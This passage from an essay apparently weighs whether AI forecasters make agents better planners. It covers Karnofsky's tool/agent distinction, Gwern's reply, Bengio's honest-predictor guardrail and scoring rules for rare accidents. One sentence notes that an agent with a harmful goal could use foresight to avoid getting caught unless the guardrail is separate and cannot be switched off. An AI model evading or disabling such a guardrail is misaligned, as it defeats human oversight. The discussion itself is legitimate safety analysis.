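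Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* does not list transfer to planning among its dangers. Its concerns are that people will trust poor tools or lose the habit of thinking for themselves, that powerful actors will use AI for manipulation, and that access to the best systems will be unequal. Misplaced trust is less of a problem for forecasting than for most other AI tools of this kind, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. Unequal access is a more serious problem for forecasting. *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes how whoever has the best tools could turn an information advantage into money or political power, then use that to stay ahead. This danger comes from people planning better, and it would exist without AI agents. A public forecaster might reduce it by giving more people access to good forecasts.

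### A forecaster inside a planner

A forecaster can also improve planning without any transfer in training. Suppose the engineer's company writes a short program that does three things:

1. It asks a language model for twenty ways to repair the payment service.
2. It asks a forecaster for the probability that each one will have the service healthy by six o'clock.
3. It carries out the repair with the highest probability.

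Together the two models make a planner, even though neither has learned anything new. The charity's forecaster could therefore make agents more capable even if Claim 1 is false.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, an essay last edited in July 2024, describes this danger. It says people once hoped that the earliest goal-seeking agents would plan badly, giving everyone time to learn how to control them. But if good forecasters and planners already exist, an agent can consult them as soon as it has a goal. The essay suggests that it might therefore be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools. Developers have since built capable agents, so slowing down work on forecasters now would no longer ensure that the first agents are weak.

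A forecaster trained only on news would make a poor component of a planning system, since the engineer needs to know what each repair will cause. A leading model did badly on questions about the effects of actions in the game Freeciv, and a planner tends to pick the options that its forecaster overrates. But ministers want to know what a policy would cause, so the charity would probably try to improve its forecaster's ability to predict the effects of actions.

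Limiting how many questions a user can ask each day could make a forecasting system less useful for automated planning. A minister may ask a dozen questions in a day and would hardly be affected. A program that considers ten actions at each of five steps has 100,000 plans to compare, so it would have to be very selective about which ones it asked about. Such a limit can't be enforced on a model that anyone can download.

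### Tools, agents and the honest predictor

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the early 2010s that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The software scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the action it calculates to be best.

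The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that people will keep turning tools into agents, partly for economic reasons. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed, so a competitor who removes the human gains a large advantage. People also stop checking advice that is usually right, as drivers do with navigation. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same commercial point about current AI companies, whose users want agents.

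Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system smarter. A system that chooses which data to collect, or how long to think about a question, can learn more from the same effort. Forecasting models already do some of this by choosing their own searches. An agent can also learn when acting doesn't help and refrain, so in principle it never has to do worse than a tool. An opposing view is that language models get most of their ability from predicting fixed text, so a passive predictor may remain the most intelligent part of the system. Even if so, people could build an agent around it.

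A tool might also recommend using an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for a controller's goal may be to use the AI as an agent, because the AI is one of the controller's most powerful resources. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* raises a similar worry, that a system asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an agent to do it.

That reply concerns the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a predictor with no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) think the danger comes from unintended goals, which models pick up by imitating people and by earning rewards for the effects of their answers. Their predictor would instead learn to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training data would mark most text as someone's claim, so that the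 model treats a person's goals as facts to explain and doesn't adopt them. Its training would never reward it for what happens after people use its predictions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through goals of its own.

Bengio accepts that a predictor can become a planner. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that one could build an agent by asking the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. He considers this safer because the predictor has no reason to lie. The paper's guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse, so a criminal could still use an honest predictor to find the plan most likely to work. Wiblin also raised the concern that the design may arrive too late to matter, since frontier models advance quickly and are expensive to match.

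The guarantees don't apply to ordinary forecasters like the charity's. Training on settled questions avoids one of the dangers Bengio describes, because a forecast can't change the outcome of an event that has already happened. But these forecasters usually start as language models that learned by imitating human text, which he counts as another danger.

### Agents that foresee harm

Better foresight could also make an agent safer. If the engineer's agent expects a restart to erase the queue of half-finished payments, it is less likely to erase the queue. In Madapathi's simulations, planners with a better model of how the system worked caused fewer safety violations on unfamiliar actions.

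Bengio and colleagues want to use their predictor as a guardrail that blocks actions that raise the odds of harm too much compared with doing nothing. Suppose the chance of losing payments is 1% if the agent does nothing, 2% if it restarts the service and 10% if it moves the database. The restart roughly doubles the odds of harm, and the move multiplies them by 11. A guardrail that allows up to a fivefold increase would permit the restart and block the move.

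This protects against accidents when an agent's instructions are good. An agent with a harmful goal could use the same foresight to avoid getting caught, unless the guardrail is separate and the agent can't switch it off.

The usual forecasting reward, the Brier score, also does little to teach a model about rare disasters. Suppose an action destroys data 1% of the time and a forecaster says 0.01%. This error adds only 0.0001 to its expected Brier score, a hundredth of what it would add by saying 40% when the true probability is 50%. A logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, would penalise the first error almost twice as much as the second. A charity that wants its forecaster to make agents safer could use that score and include many questions about accidents and side effects.
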